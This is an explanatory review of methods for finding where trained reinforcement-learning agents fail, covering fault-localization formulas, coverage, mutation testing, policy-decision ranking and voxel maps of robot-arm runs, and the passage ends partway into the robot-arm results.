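# Locating the states where a trained agent fails: fault localization, coverage, mutation testing and adversarial search

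## Policies, failures and three ideas from software testing

Testing a trained agent means running it in many situations and checking whether it does what its makers want. The agent may steer a car, move a robot arm or play a video game. It makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. A neural network usually makes these decisions, so engineers can't find a mistaken rule by reading the program. Such an agent can score very well on average and still fail repeatedly from a few situations that ordinary test runs rarely reach. Researchers are increasingly trying to find those situations automatically. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) covers 18 papers on testing and verifying such agents, more than half of them from 2022 or early 2023.

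Several of the methods come from ordinary software testing, a much older field. Programmers rank lines of code by how often failing tests run them, measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, and plant faults to see whether the tests catch them. Each idea needs some adapting before it can be used on an agent, and it keeps its known weaknesses.

### The agent, the episode and the oracle

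CartPole, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), is simple enough to illustrate all the basic terms. A pole is hinged to a cart that runs along a track. Fifty times a second, the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force to keep the pole from falling over. The *state* at any moment consists of four numbers: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and turning speed of the pole. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Mazouni and colleagues describe how this usually works: a neural network takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action, and the agent takes the most probable one.

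An *episode*, or run, goes from a starting state to an end state. In the common version of CartPole, it ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from upright, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre of the track, or after 500 steps. The settings that start an episode are its *configuration*. In CartPole, these are the four starting numbers, which the standard exercise draws at random from a narrow band around zero. For a self-driving car, they would include the road layout and the positions of other traffic.

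A *failure oracle* is the rule that decides what counts as failing. An obvious oracle for CartPole fails every episode that ends before step 500. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) mentions another, which passes any run that earns at least three quarters of the policy's maximal reward. CartPole gives one point per step, so the same run, if the pole drops at step 450, fails under the first oracle and passes under the second.

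When testers can't specify the right answer for a given situation, they can compare several runs with each other, a practice called metamorphic testing. For example, a program that adds two numbers should give the same result in either order. Similarly, if a CartPole agent pushes right in some state, it should push left in the mirror image of that state. A policy that breaks this symmetry may still balance the pole perfectly well, so a broken symmetry is weaker evidence of a fault than a fallen pole.

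### Why random testing misses rare failures

Suppose a policy fails in 1 of every 10,000 episodes when the configuration is random. One episode passes with probability 0.9999, and n independent episodes all pass with probability 0.9999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, that number has to drop to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

So the tester needs almost 30,000 episodes, or roughly three divided by the failure rate, to be fairly sure of seeing at least one failure. A tester who stops after 1,000 episodes has a 9.5% chance of seeing any failure, and will most likely report a perfect record.

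Running 30,000 episodes of CartPole takes very little time. In a driving simulator where an episode takes one minute, it takes 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous running. One failure seldom reveals a pattern, and collecting ten takes 100,000 episodes on average.

The failure rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across configurations. A rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that the policy always fails from one small cluster of configurations, which random starts hit once in 10,000 tries, or that it has a tiny chance of failing from any configuration because of random disturbances that the starting conditions don't predict. Only the first case has a *failure region*, a set of neighbouring states or configurations from which the agent fails unusually often. Methods that search for failure regions rely on the assumptions that such regions exist and that more failures can be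 found close to the first.

### Three things a search might locate

Suppose the CartPole network has learned a wrong response in one small region of its state space. When the pole leans a few degrees to the right and is swinging further right, the cart should move right to get back underneath it, but this policy pushes it left. Episodes from ordinary starts rarely reach that region.

A tester might want a list of the important states, meaning those where the outcome depends heavily on which action the agent takes. In CartPole, a wrong push does little harm when the pole is nearly upright, because the next push corrects it, but it may be impossible to correct when the pole is at nine degrees and falling. Pouget and colleagues scored CartPole states by the importance of the policy's decisions and found the high scores where the pole is close to falling, although the pole spends most of its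 time near the centre. A high score doesn't mean that the policy makes a mistake in that state, since it may choose correctly in every important state.

A second target is the set of configurations from which the policy fails. A tester can start the simulator in one of these to watch a failure, which is valuable in itself, but they don't show which later decision went wrong. An episode that starts with the cart off centre may fail two seconds later after passing through the faulty corner of the state space, and episodes with quite different starts may pass through the same corner.

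The third is the *decisive step* of a failed episode, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Suppose the pole falls at step 130 and the wrong push came at step 112. To test this, a tester replays the episode up to step 112, substitutes a push to the right, and lets the policy continue to see whether the pole stays up. A correction at step 113 or 114 might also have worked, but from step 118 on, no correction would have prevented the fall. The decisive step is 112, even though the failure became certain only at 118 and the oracle detected it only at 130. If the environment is random, a single replay proves little, so the tester has to repeat it many times. Changing a harmless early push can also prevent the fall by luck, so calling a change a "correction" requires an independent idea of which action was wrong.

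A method that finds one of the three may be useless for finding the others, and a description such as "finds critical states" does not make clear which one the method finds.

An agent is not to blame for a failure that no policy could have avoided. If CartPole starts with the pole at 11.9 degrees and falling fast, the pole passes the 12-degree limit at the next step whichever way the agent pushes, so every policy fails. Similarly, if a pedestrian steps out two metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, the driver has about a seventh of a second to respond, and no driver could stop in time. Such failures result from physics or careless simulator settings. An agent can be blamed only for the shortfall between its own chance of success from a given configuration and the best chance any policy could have from there. When no policy can succeed, that shortfall is zero.

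A search that only counts failures will tend to drift toward impossible configurations, because those produce failures most reliably. The best achievable chance of success from a configuration is usually unknown, but one success from it, by another policy, a planning program or a human, proves that the failure was avoidable, whereas even a hundred further failures don't prove that it wasn't. In a system as simple as CartPole, a computer can sometimes prove that a failure was unavoidable by trying every sequence of actions. Two possible pushes over 20 steps make about a million sequences, and if the pole falls in all of them, no policy could have saved it.

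### Ranking suspects: spectrum-based fault localization

*Spectrum-based fault localization* (SBFL) began as a way to shorten debugging, which takes up much of a programmer's time. A tool records which lines of the program each test runs. In *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, Jones and Harrold (2005) describe Tarantula, their tool based on the idea that lines run mainly by failing tests are more likely to be faulty than lines run mainly by passing tests. The original tool colored the first kind red, the second kind green and lines run by a mix of both yellow.

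Their demonstration is a short program that should return the middle one of three numbers x, y and z. One line copies y where it should copy x, so the program wrongly returns 1 on the input 2, 1, 3. On 3, 3, 5 it executes the same lines but returns the right answer, because x and y are equal. An older method ruled out every line that any passing test had executed, so here it would rule out every line the failing test executed, including the faulty one. Tarantula allows for a faulty line being executed by some passing tests. With six tests, one of them failing, it gives the faulty line a score of 0.83, the highest in the program. The correct condition just above, which leads to the faulty line, comes second with 0.71.

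Fault localization for agents needs the same tolerance, because a policy that pushes the wrong way sometimes still succeeds. Episodes take the place of tests, and states take the place of lines of code. Exact states almost never recur in CartPole, so a *state abstraction* has to group similar states before anything can be counted. Pouget and colleagues rank these groups, while *VoxelSBFL* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) ranks small cubes of the space through which a robot arm moves.

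Four counts go into the *suspiciousness score* of a state:

- **ef**: failing episodes that visit the state
- **ep**: passing episodes that visit it
- **nf**: failing episodes that do not visit it
- **np**: passing episodes that do not visit it

Write F for all failing episodes (ef + nf) and P for all passing ones (ep + np). The two best-known formulas are then:

Tarantula = (ef / F) / (ef / F + ep / P)

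Ochiai = ef / √(F × (ef + ep))

Tarantula compares the share of failing episodes that visit the state with the share of passing episodes that do. Ochiai is the geometric mean of two fractions: the share of failures that involve the state (ef / F) and the share of visits to the state that end in failure (ef / (ef + ep)). It comes from biology, where researchers use it to measure how alike two rows of yes-or-no data are. Abreu, Zoeteweij and colleagues (2009), in *A practical evaluation of spectrum-based fault localization*, write the pass-or-fail results of all runs as a column of zeros and ones and look for the program part whose record of activity is most like that column.

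Take ten CartPole episodes, of which four fail and six pass, and three states.

| State | ef | ep | nf | np | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

For B, Tarantula gives (4/4) / (4/4 + 1/6) = 0.86 and Ochiai gives 4 / √(4 × 5) = 0.89, so B looks like the faulty one. All ten episodes visit A, perhaps because it is the upright position near the start, so visiting A doesn't help distinguish failing episodes from passing ones. Only one episode visited C, and it failed. Tarantula ranks C first, while Ochiai ranks it last.

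Abreu and colleagues explain this by noting that Tarantula gives a state 1.00 if no passing run visits it, whether one failing run visits it or four. This is a serious problem when there are many states. If a harmless state appears in just one of these ten episodes, at random, there is a 40% chance that the episode is a failing one. With 1,000 such states, about 400 would tie for first place in Tarantula's ranking.

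Whether Ochiai's ranking is right depends on how many faults the policy has. If a single fault causes all four failures, the faulty state should appear in all four episodes, so it cannot be C. If the policy has two unrelated faults, C may be the only evidence of the second, and Ochiai ranks it below a state that every episode visits. Jones and Harrold restricted their conclusions to programs with one fault each, and the programs that Abreu and colleagues used also had one fault each, but a trained policy may have more.

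A deeper limit of both formulas is that they measure association with failure, so they cannot separate a cause from its aftermath. Suppose that B always leads to a state D, in which the pole leans nine degrees, and that the agent reaches D in no other way. The same four failing episodes and the same passing one visit D, so D has the same four counts as B and gets the same scores. Yet the agent may act perfectly in D and only have to cope with what it did in B. The aftermath often has an even stronger association with failure than the cause. Suppose the four failing episodes, but not the passing one, also reach a state E, with the pole at 11.9 degrees and still falling. E scores 1.00 under both formulas and outranks B, although no action in E could have prevented the failure.

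Abreu and colleagues distinguish between a *fault*, which is the underlying cause, an *error*, which is a system state that may lead to failure, and a *failure*, which is the event of the system doing the wrong thing. In the example, the fault is in the network's weights, D is an error and the fall is the failure. Programmers who follow an SBFL list look at each line in turn, and Jones and Harrold assume that they recognise the faulty one when they reach it, so the ranking only has to bring them near it. Nobody can recognise a fault by looking at a state of CartPole, so the tester has to change the action there and continue the episode, which is the kind of experiment that the decisive step requires.

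Jones and Harrold tested Tarantula on 122 faulty versions of seven small C programs. For 14% of the versions, a programmer following the list would find the fault after reading less than 1% of the executable code, and for 56%, after reading less than 10%. The best rival technique reached the 1% mark for about 5% of versions. Abreu and colleagues compared nine formulas on 162 faulty versions, and Ochiai did best, by 4% on average over the second-best formula and by up to 30% for individual faults. Beyond about ten failing runs the ranking hardly improved, and extra passing runs sometimes made it worse. Ten failing runs are easy to collect when a test fails every time, but the agent that fails once in 10,000 episodes would need about 100,000 episodes to produce them, so SBFL has little to offer until another method has found the failures.

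Researchers had planted most of the faults in these experiments by hand. In *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017) tested whether that matters, using 2,995 artificial faults and 310 real ones that developers had made and later fixed in the same programs. On the artificial faults, Ochiai beat Tarantula, as in earlier work, ranking the faulty line higher in 1,255 cases and lower in one. On the real faults, it ranked the line higher in 66 cases, lower in 12 and equally in 232, and the difference was not statistically significant. On average, a programmer would have read 4.1% of the code to find the fault with Ochiai and 4.3% with Tarantula. After accounting for differences between faults, the choice of formula explained at most 2% of the remaining variation.

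Pearson and colleagues re-ran ten published comparisons between techniques in this way. On real faults, four of the results reversed and the other six became insignificant. This makes the disagreement over state C less pressing, at least for software. It also shows that a technique can clearly outperform another on planted faults yet have no advantage on real ones.

### Coverage criteria

A *coverage criterion* measures how much of a system a set of tests has exercised. The CartPole oracle can itself serve as the program under test:

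```
def failed(angle, position):
    if abs(angle) > 12:
        return True
    if abs(position) > 2.4:
        return True
    return False
```

Here "abs" removes the minus sign, so leaning left counts the same as leaning right. We could test this code with three inputs: an angle of 15 with position 0, which should give True; an angle of 0 with position 3, which should also give True; and 0 with 0, which should give False. The first test executes two of the five statements, so its statement coverage is 40%. Together, the three tests execute all five statements and make each "if" condition true at least once and false at least once, so statement coverage and decision coverage are both 100%. Stricter criteria exist, and the US aviation regulator requires one of them for the most critical flight software.

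Coverage is appealing because a test can't reveal a fault in a line it never executes. It is an open question whether more coverage means more faults found. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the test suites of five large Java programs and compared each set's coverage with the share of artificial faults it caught. Coverage and fault detection generally rose together, sometimes very closely, but sets with high coverage also contain more tests. When they compared only sets of equal size, the correlation dropped to low or moderate. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell from above 0.80 to practically zero, while in another program it stayed between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter coverage criteria predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage.

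Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, object to comparing test sets of equal size. They argue that size is not a nuisance factor to hold constant, and that dividing random test sets into equal-sized groups is unrealistic. Developers add tests to increase coverage, so size and coverage naturally grow together. The objection affects how much fault detection can be attributed to coverage, but it doesn't undermine Inozemtseva and Holmes's practical advice to use low coverage to find neglected parts of a program without treating high coverage as proof of good tests. For agents, the analogue is coverage of the state space, so a tester also has to choose the state abstraction, which determines what counts as covered.

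### Mutation testing

The three tests above have full coverage, but they may still miss faults. *Mutation testing* is meant to measure how good tests are by damaging the program on purpose. A tool makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small fault, and runs the tests on all of them. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests distinguish from the original.

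Here are four mutants of the oracle. The first changes "> 12" to "< 12", and the test with an angle of 15 catches it because it now returns False. The second omits the position check, and the test with position 3 catches it. The third raises the angle limit from 12 degrees to 14. All three tests still give the expected answers, since 15 exceeds both limits. The fourth removes the "abs" around the angle, and the tests miss it too because none of them has a pole that leans left. The tests catch two of the four mutants, a score of 50%, despite 100% coverage. The fourth mutant would be a serious bug in real use because it would miss every fall to the left. Adding tests with angles of 13 and −15 would catch the third and fourth mutants, respectively.

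Some mutants survive because they aren't faulty. Inozemtseva and Holmes give the example of a loop that counts up by one and stops when the counter equals 10. Changing "equals" to "is at least" doesn't change the program's behaviour. No test can detect such an *equivalent mutant*, and no algorithm can recognise all of them, so the highest achievable mutation score is uncertain.

Mutation testing assumes that tests which catch small artificial faults also catch real ones. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined 357 real faults from five Java programs, along with 230,000 mutants. For 73% of the real faults, adding the test that exposed the fault to the developers' earlier tests increased the number of mutants caught. In a separate experiment with automatically generated tests, mutation score correlated more strongly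 with the detection of real faults than statement coverage did.

That is decent support, but Chen and colleagues point to a later experiment on 231 of the same faults. When test sets were held to a fixed size, the correlation between mutation score and real fault detection fell to weak or negligible. The dispute over size therefore applies to mutation testing as well as coverage.

The other reservation is that mutants fail to represent some kinds of fault. Just and colleagues examined by hand the 95 faults that had no matching mutant. Better tools could have produced a suitable mutant for 32 of them. For the remaining 63, about 17% of all the faults, they saw no obvious way to produce one, and in 37 of those the programmer had written the wrong algorithm. Mutants imitate coding slips such as a wrong sign or a missing line. A neural network's behaviour is learned, and its faults are arguably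 closer to a wrong algorithm, in that it learns a mistaken response over a whole range of states. Anyone who plants faults in a trained agent therefore has to show that they resemble the faults that training produces.

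## Ranking a policy's decisions by their effect on success

Fault localization needs failing runs, and a good policy produces very few. Pouget and colleagues therefore cause failures themselves. They run a trained policy for thousands of episodes and overrule some of its decisions in each one. If overruling the policy in a certain state usually leads to failure, and following it there usually leads to success, the policy's decision in that state is important. As far as they knew, nobody had used spectrum-based fault localization (SBFL) on reinforcement learning before.

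The researchers wanted to explain policies rather than debug them. They suspected that trained policies are needlessly complicated, and that only a few of the many decisions in an episode improve on a simple default action. Ranking the states would show where those decisions are.

### Overruling the policy

The simple habit is called the *default action*. In the main experiments, the default is to repeat the previous action, so a CartPole agent that has just pushed left pushes left again. Users can choose another default, such as a random action.

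The first time the agent reaches a state in an episode, the program decides at random whether to overrule the policy there. The probability of overruling was 40% in CartPole and 20% in MiniGrid (a small grid world where the agent has to get past a wall) and 23 Atari video games. The program keeps each choice for the rest of the episode, even if the agent returns to the state, and chooses again in the next episode. Making these choices as states come up avoids making them for states the agent never reaches. The rate needs tuning because every run fails if it is too high, and if it is too low, the program overrules too few decisions to learn much about them.

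Pouget and colleagues count a run as a pass if its reward reaches a set threshold. In CartPole the threshold was 200, the maximum in the version they used, so the pole had to stay up for the whole episode. In other environments, they adjusted the threshold until passes and failures were roughly balanced, which could put it far below the policy's normal reward. In the game Hero, a run needed only 910 points to pass, while the trained policy averages 13,414. They point out that a decision will not count as important if it only matters after the run has reached the threshold.

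The state abstraction for CartPole rounds the four numbers that describe a state and drops their minus signs. The pole's angle, for example, falls into groups about 2.3 degrees wide. CartPole's symmetry justifies grouping a state with its mirror image, but the code drops each sign separately, so it also groups a pole that leans right and is swinging further right with one that leans right and is swinging back up. A policy could handle one of these well and the other badly, and the group's score would blend the two. For Atari, the abstraction shrinks the screen to 18 by 14 grey pixels.

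The whole procedure is cheap. Ranking the CartPole states took 5,000 episodes and less than ten minutes.

### The four counts, and a definition that points the wrong way

In ordinary SBFL, the four counts separate runs that executed a line from runs that didn't. Here, a state's counts include only runs that visited it, and they separate those that kept the policy's action in that state from those that replaced it.

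Pouget and colleagues write that "executed" means the run kept the policy's own action. Taken literally, this definition would reverse the ranking. Ochiai and Tarantula give high scores when "executed" goes with failure, so states where keeping the policy's action leads to failure would rank first, and states where success depends on that action would rank last. The appendix doesn't correct the definition, and McNamee and Chockler (2021), in *Causal policy ranking*, repeat it. Yet the published results show the important states at the top. When the agent keeps its policy only in high-ranked states, it recovers its performance much faster than when it keeps it in randomly chosen ones, which could not happen if the ranking were reversed. The consistent reading is that "executed" means the run replaced the policy's action with the default action. The default action then corresponds to the suspicious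 line of code, and the formula measures how strongly it goes with failure.

An invented example has 200 CartPole runs, half of which fail, and four states. In the first, the pole is upright and almost still. In the second, it is tilted and falling, and the policy pushes the right way. In the third, the policy makes a mistake, and repeating the last push would usually have been better. In the fourth, the pole will fall whatever the policy does.

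| State | Replaced, failed | Replaced, passed | Kept, failed | Kept, passed | Ochiai, consistent reading | Ochiai, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Tilted | 34 | 6 | 18 | 42 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Mistake | 6 | 14 | 24 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Beyond saving | 20 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Of the runs that visited the tilted state, 52 failed, 40 replaced the policy's action, and 34 did both, so the consistent reading gives it a score of 34 / √(52 × 40) = 0.75. This is the highest score in the table, and the mistake gets the lowest. The printed definition puts the mistake first and the tilted state last. The misprint therefore accidentally describes a crude method for finding faults, which would list the decisions that the policy would be better off without. The published experiments test only the ranking by importance.

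When actions are replaced at random, chance alone determines which runs overrule the policy in a given state, so earlier events can't explain why those runs fail more often. This should separate the cause of a failure from its aftermath, which SBFL can't do from ordinary runs. In the tilted state, 85% of runs fail with the replacement and 30% without it, a difference of 55 percentage points. The difference is zero in the upright state, and also zero when the pole is beyond saving, since every run then fails whatever the agent does. Where the policy makes a mistake, the difference is minus 50 points, meaning that replacing its action reduces failures. Ochiai only partly preserves this separation, because it ranks the state where the pole is beyond saving second, well above the upright one, although no decision matters in either.

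The program also tests each decision while overruling many others in the same run, a limit that no formula can remove. The CartPole scores therefore describe how much a decision matters to an agent when about 40% of its decisions are already overruled. An agent that made all its other decisions itself might easily recover from having that one overruled.

Besides Ochiai and Tarantula, Pouget and colleagues use the formulas Wong-II and Zoltar. Wong-II subtracts the number of passing runs with a replacement from the number of failing runs with one. Zoltar gives a very low score to any state where some runs fail without the replacement and others pass with it. The researchers make a separate ranking from each of the four formulas, test all four, and report whichever does best at each point.

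### Testing the ranking by pruning

Nobody has a list of the important states to check the ranking against, so Pouget and colleagues test it indirectly. They *prune* the policy by having the agent follow it only in the top-ranked states and take the default action everywhere else. Then they add states back in order of rank and watch how quickly the reward recovers. A good ranking should restore most of the reward with few states.

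The table shows how much of the original policy the agent needed to regain 90% of its reward, for the SBFL ranking and for a random one. "States" is the share of ranked states in which the agent follows the policy, and "Steps" is the share of time steps in which it does so.

| Environment | States, SBFL | States, random | Steps, SBFL | Steps, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
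| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Krull | 75% | 99% | 35% | 98% |
| Demon Attack | 20% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |

The CartPole and Pong results are strong on both measures. In CartPole, the agent can repeat its previous push 78% of the time and still earn 90% of its usual reward, as long as it follows the policy at the right moments.

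The bottom two rows look good only if one counts states. In Demon Attack, the pruned agent follows the policy in a fifth of the states but spends 98% of its time in them, so pruning has barely simplified the policy. Most of the Atari results are similar. With the SBFL ranking, the pruned agent regained 90% of the reward in 17 of the 23 games, but in 13 of those it still followed the policy in at least 84% of steps. In Phoenix, a random ranking needed fewer steps than SBFL.

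The same effect explains the odd results of a simpler method, which ranks states by how often the agent visits them. Suppose CartPole has 1,000 groups of states, and the agent spends 70% of its time in 100 of them, all close to upright. A ranking by frequency restores these first. With only 10% of the states restored, the agent follows its policy 70% of the time, so it does well. The ranking is wasteful when measured in steps, because it restores the policy first where almost any push would do, and only later in the rare states where the pole is falling. In tests by Pouget and colleagues, ranking by frequency looked strong when measured by states and much weaker when measured by steps. Wong-II shares some of this bias, because its score is a raw difference between counts. If the agent visits one state ten times as often as another and the failure rates are the same, the first state's score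 is ten times as far from zero.

In six Atari games, including Alien and Boxing, the pruned agent never regained 90% of the reward, even with every ranked state restored. This was due more to the number of runs collected than to the ranking. The agent takes the default action in any state that didn't appear in those runs. In Boxing, such states made up 75% of those it visited, and it recovered only 30% of its performance. In four of the six games, the agent did regain 50% of the reward. Better abstractions also help. One written for Breakout, which records only the positions of the ball and paddle, needed more states than the generic one (40% instead of 10%) but fewer steps (41% instead of 54%).

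Two scoring choices inflate these numbers. The SBFL result is the best of four rankings, chosen after seeing how each performed, while the random result was not selected this way. The curves also keep the earlier, better result when restoring more states makes the agent worse, which does happen. This second choice also raises the random ranking's results. Neither choice is likely to explain the gap between 31% and 65%, but small differences between rankings mean little.

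The ranking measures how important a decision is relative to the default action, so the choice of default matters as well. With random actions as the default, the CartPole agent had to follow its policy in 61% of steps instead of 22%, and performance no longer recovered in three Atari games where it previously had. In MiniGrid, the ranking marks the places where the agent has to turn as more important than the straight stretches. This is sensible but almost automatic, because the default and the policy both keep going on a straight stretch.

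### Importance is not fault

An experiment with two CartPole policies shows why a tester can't treat the ranking as a list of likely faults. One policy averaged the full 200 points. The other, which Pouget and colleagues had stopped training early, averaged 97. The researchers ranked the states using the good policy, then compared the two policies' actions in each state. Overall, the policies chose the same action about 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. In the top 10% of states by Tarantula score, they agreed 80% of the time.

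So the weak policy had already learned most of the important decisions, and most of its differences from the good policy ranked lower. An engineer who started at the top of the list would mostly find decisions that were fine. Pouget and colleagues take this as a sign that training gets the most important states right first. They may be right, but the experiment covers only one pair of policies in one simple environment, and it counts disagreements without measuring how much they lower the score. Disagreeing on a fifth of the most important decisions could easily account for much of the gap between 97 points and 200.

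The ranking can miss a mistake in several ways. If the default action would have been better, the state ranks at the bottom, as in the invented example. If the default is just as bad, replacing the policy's action changes nothing, and the state looks unimportant. A poor decision can still rank high if the default is even worse. These problems arise because the score compares the policy's action with the default, whereas finding a fault requires comparing it with the best action available.

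### Other ways to measure importance

McNamee and Chockler replace the SBFL formulas with a direct estimate of each decision's causal effect. A decision's score is the expected reward when the agent takes it, minus the expected reward when the agent takes a random action instead. This avoids the problem with hopeless states, which score zero. A negative score means the decision is worse than a random one. But in 20 MiniGrid layouts where the agent has to avoid lava, pruning by this score worked only about as well as pruning by SBFL. They call the results preliminary and recommend the method mainly because its scores are easier to interpret.

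*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a stricter version of this idea: infer from a recorded episode which random events must have occurred, then replay the episode with the same events and one action changed. Any difference in the outcome must then come from that action. Because the comparison covers a single episode, the method is closer to finding a decisive step than to ranking states across thousands of runs.

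Another option is to train a second neural network to do the overruling, as *RICE* (2024) does using a method called StateMask. The network learns to replace the agent's actions with random ones at some steps while keeping the final reward as close as possible to the original. It therefore keeps the agent's own actions at the steps that matter, which gives each step an importance score.

All these methods score decisions one at a time. In *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking*, Levin and Chockler (2023) argue that a single decision rarely matters much in a complex environment and that groups of decisions often work together. They collect successful runs that kept the policy in only a few states and failed runs that replaced it in only a few, then use a statistical technique to find states that keep appearing together. In the Atari games Bowling and Krull, these groups clearly beat SBFL. In Krull,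 one version also beat ranking by frequency when counted in steps. In Bowling, ranking by frequency did about as well even on that measure, and in many other games the groups beat one of the two older rankings but lost to the other. Levin and Chockler rank the groups by pruning the policy to each group alone and measuring the reward, so the final pruning test is not very independent of the method.

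Ranking by frequency is still in use. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) simplifies decision-tree policies by removing the least-visited branches first, but checks the reward after each batch, so a rarely used branch can stay if it matters.

### Checking whether the important decisions are right

*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) ranks states by importance, then checks what the policy does in the top-ranked ones. The second step is needed because a decision can be important without being faulty. Chockler also worked on the original SBFL ranking.

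Their method needs a complete model of the environment, with every state, every action and the probability of each result. For each action in each state, it calculates the best possible chance of staying safe, assuming perfect decisions from then on. The importance of a state is the difference between this chance for its best action and for its worst. For example, the importance is 1 if a push to the right could still save the pole and a push to the left would certainly drop it, and 0 if the pole falls either way. This calculation doesn't use a default action, and the method hasn't used the policy yet.

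The method then looks up the policy's choices in the most important states and deletes the alternatives from the model. For every state, it recalculates an optimistic bound, which assumes that the policy makes the safest choice in every unchecked state, and a pessimistic bound, which assumes the most dangerous choice. A state is proved safe if its pessimistic bound is high enough, and the policy fails from there if even the optimistic bound is too low. A bad decision makes the states that lead to it more important in the next round, so the search works backwards from the danger until it has mapped the whole unsafe region.

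Pranger and colleagues trained a policy from a single starting position in a small grid world with lava and slippery tiles. They needed 33 look-ups to classify all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. When they chose states at random and kept the same calculations, they needed look-ups in nearly every state. A second policy, trained from random starting positions, was safe in every state where safety was possible.

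They also tested five drone policies, each for a different wind strength, on a model with 25,517 states. In the three weakest winds, the policies were safe wherever any policy could have been. In the two strongest, they were unsafe in 15 and 775 states, respectively, from which a safe flight was possible. Pruning experiments can't separate these avoidable failures from unavoidable ones, but this method does so automatically.

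The proofs hold only if the model is accurate, and few realistic simulators come with a full table of transition probabilities. Large state spaces are also a problem. For the Atari game Skiing, which has about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but it can miss an unsafe state if none of the tested states in its group fails.

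*COOL-MC* (2026) analyzes a policy that orders blood platelets for a hospital. It replaces one order size with another in every state where the policy chooses the first, then recalculates the exact probability of events such as running out of stock. This doesn't isolate the effect of the decision in any single state, but it does show whether a specific alternative would have been better.

Morán, Bertolino and colleagues (2023), in *Fault Localization for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for faults directly, using CartPole and a lunar-landing game. They call their method the first for locating faults in reinforcement learning, and they don't cite Pouget and colleagues. They watched 100 ordinary episodes without ever overruling the agent, divided the pole's angle into 20 ranges, and ranked the ranges by how much more often low-scoring episodes visited them. To test this, they planted a fault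 in the reward that took 25 points from the agent whenever the pole was in a narrow range just to one side of upright. They trained 30 agents in each game with this fault, and the faulty range usually ranked at or near the top. Neighbouring ranges also scored high, since the pole passes through them on its way in and out.

The CartPole experiment doesn't show that the method can find states where an agent acts wrongly under correct scoring. The episodes scored between 10 and −68, and CartPole normally never takes points away, so the penalty must still have applied during testing. Any episode that entered the faulty range lost points whatever the agent did next, which made it more likely to land in the low-scoring half. To a large extent, the method found the place where the scoring was wrong. It also always counts the bottom half of the episodes as failures, so it would list suspicious states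 even for a perfect agent.

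## Mapping where a robot arm's failed runs go

Morán and colleagues ranked ranges of a single number, the angle of a pole. Kanwal and colleagues do something similar in three dimensions. Their method, VoxelSBFL, divides the space around a robot arm into small cubes, or *voxels*, and scores each one by how many failed and successful runs pass through it.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) control the arms in the study. A VLA is a neural network that takes in camera images, a written instruction such as "pick up the apple" and the current state of the robot's joints, and outputs the robot's next movements. Ordinary control software then turns these into motor commands. Some failure-detection methods use the network's internal signals, which testers can't always access, but VoxelSBFL needs only the gripper's recorded positions and each run's result.

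A simple plot makes the idea plausible. Kanwal and colleagues drew the paths of one VLA, Pi0, as seen from above, and found mostly failed runs in one part of the workspace and mostly successful runs in another.

### From recorded paths to a map

The program first assigns each recorded gripper position to a voxel. It subtracts the corner of the grid from the position, divides by the voxel width and rounds down. With a corner at (−1, −1, 0) and voxels 0.02 wide, the position (0.53, 0.11, 0.27) belongs to voxel (76, 55, 13). The first index, for example, is 1.53 / 0.02 = 76.5, rounded down to 76. If the coordinates are in metres, as the object positions are, these voxels are 2 centimetres wide.

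Next, the program lists the voxels that each run visits, in no particular order. It lists a voxel only once per run, however many recorded positions fall inside it, so a run in which the arm hovers in one place doesn't dominate the counts. From these lists and the results of the runs, the program computes the usual four counts for each voxel and puts them into a formula such as Tarantula or Ochiai.

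The formulas produce numbers on different scales, so the program converts each voxel's score into a percentile. If L voxels score lower, E voxels have the same score (including the voxel itself) and the map contains N voxels, then:

percentile = (L + (E − 1) / 2) / (N − 1)

In a map of 5,001 voxels, a voxel that scores higher than 4,900 others and ties with 10 gets (4,900 + 10/2) / 5,000 = 0.981.

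Finally, the program scores a new run by its worst voxel, because one bad place may be enough to ruin a run. A run through voxels with percentiles of 0.20, 0.55 and 0.98 scores 0.98. The program ignores voxels that no training run visited, and a run that visits only such voxels gets a neutral 0.5.

### How well the map predicts failure

Kanwal and colleagues tested the method in simulation with four VLAs: EO1, GR00T N1.6, Pi0 and SpatialVLA. The robot had 80 steps to grasp one of seven objects and lift it at least 2 centimetres. A search program set the object's position, spreading the positions over the table but favouring those likely to cause failures. Between 55% and 71% of the runs failed, depending on the model.

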